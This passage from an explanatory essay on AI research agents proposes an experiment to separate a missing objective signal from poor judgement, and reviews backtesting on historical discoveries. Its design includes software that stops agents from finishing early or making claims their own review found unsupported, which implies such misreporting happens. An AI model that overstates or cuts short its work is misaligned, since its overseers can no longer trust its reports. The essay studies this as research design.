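In familiar fields, the improvement from 1 task to 30 is larger than the statistical uncertainty. The evidence for unfamiliar fields is weak, because the 95% confidence intervals for 1 task (954–1,011) and 30 tasks (995–1,052) overlap. The 41-point difference would mean winning about 56% of comparisons. Every task had a score, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice would help with questions without one.

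### Who sets the priorities at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities."

Raileanu's explanation would predict this division of work, since people supply the objective and the system pursues it. But a company could keep control of its priorities for other reasons, such as safety or commercial strategy. The system also needed help with tasks that people had already defined. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

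Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the slowest part of research limits the overall gain in speed. Suppose that choosing questions and judging results takes 20% of a project's time and agents do everything else a hundred times faster. The project then takes 20.8% of the original time, so it is less than five times as fast.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies changed the objective while keeping the agent and the question the same. An experiment that did so could run one agent on a set of unpublished research questions, each under four conditions.

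| | Ordinary software | Software that enforces good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | A | B |
| Question and expert ratings | C | D |

In conditions C and D, a specialist would rate each of the agent's current ideas from 1 to 10 every twelve hours. The specialist would not comment on the ideas, because advice could give the agent a method as well as a signal. In A and B, the agent would stop at the same times to list its ideas but get no ratings. The software in B and D would prevent the agent from finishing early and hold back any claim that its own review had found unsupported.

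Other experts would then review the papers without knowing which condition each came from. The organisers should mix in papers by people who had worked on the same questions for the same length of time, and edit all the papers into a common style so that the writing didn't reveal the author. If C did much better than A but B did not, the missing signal would be the better explanation. The opposite result would favour poor judgement. If only D did well, agents would need both a better signal and better discipline.

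Such an experiment would be expensive but feasible. If scores for the same kind of paper typically vary by one point on the six-point scale, detecting a one-point difference between two conditions with 80% probability would take about 16 papers per condition, or 64 across all four conditions. At $3,000 per run, the language-model credits would cost $192,000, not including graphics chips and reviewers.

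Researchers could then replace the specialist's ratings with signals that are easier to collect, such as novelty, surprise or predicted citations, to see which worked best. They would have to train copies of the same model on different rewards, and compare the copies on new questions, to also test objectives in training.

### Testing agents on past discoveries

Expert reviewers can judge a new paper but can't know what it will lead to. Tests on past discoveries could help, because later history shows which questions were fruitful. *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposed asking an AI system with no training on human knowledge to discover the Sun-centred model of the planets from observations of the night sky.

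Ordinary language models were trained on text about the discoveries, and hiding the names doesn't always fix this. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion parameters on picking which of two theories reinterpreted the existing evidence. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% without them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But even without the names, it correctly answered every question comparing Einstein's relativity with Lorentz's ether theory, apparently because it recognised the formula.

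A model trained only on old text would avoid much of this problem. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one such model, TypewriterLM. The researchers tested it and similar models with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a model that can answer questions about events after its cutoff must have been trained on later text. The models' answers were generally consistent with their cutoff dates, but the researchers couldn't rule out some leakage. TypewriterLM's cutoff is too late for the Maxwell test, because physicists in 1913 already knew about radio. A model with a cutoff of 1855 would have much less training text.

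Another approach is to limit what the system can look up. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) generates research questions from papers published before a certain date, looking for contradictions, claims with a single source and untested assumptions. It then scores the questions by what researchers in the field did over the next five years. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) sets out rules for such tests and tries them in an astronomy pilot study. The rules control which papers the system can retrieve, but the language model may still draw on later discoveries from its training data, which the paper treats as an unsolved threat to the results.

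Five years is also too short to judge some of the most important ideas. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, and most geologists rejected it until the 1960s. A system that recommended the idea in 1913 would have scored badly on a five-year test. Researchers could score the same recommendations after 5, 20 and 50 years. They could also include questions that led nowhere, such as how to explain the elements with vortex atoms.

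Researchers could use tests of this kind to run part of the proposed experiment with few resources. They could have the same historical model rank the open questions of its time under several different objectives, then compare the rankings with what happened later. This would test how well each objective guides the choice of questions, but not how well an agent investigates them, since the agent couldn't run new experiments in 1913. If every objective did badly, the model might be too weak to understand the questions.
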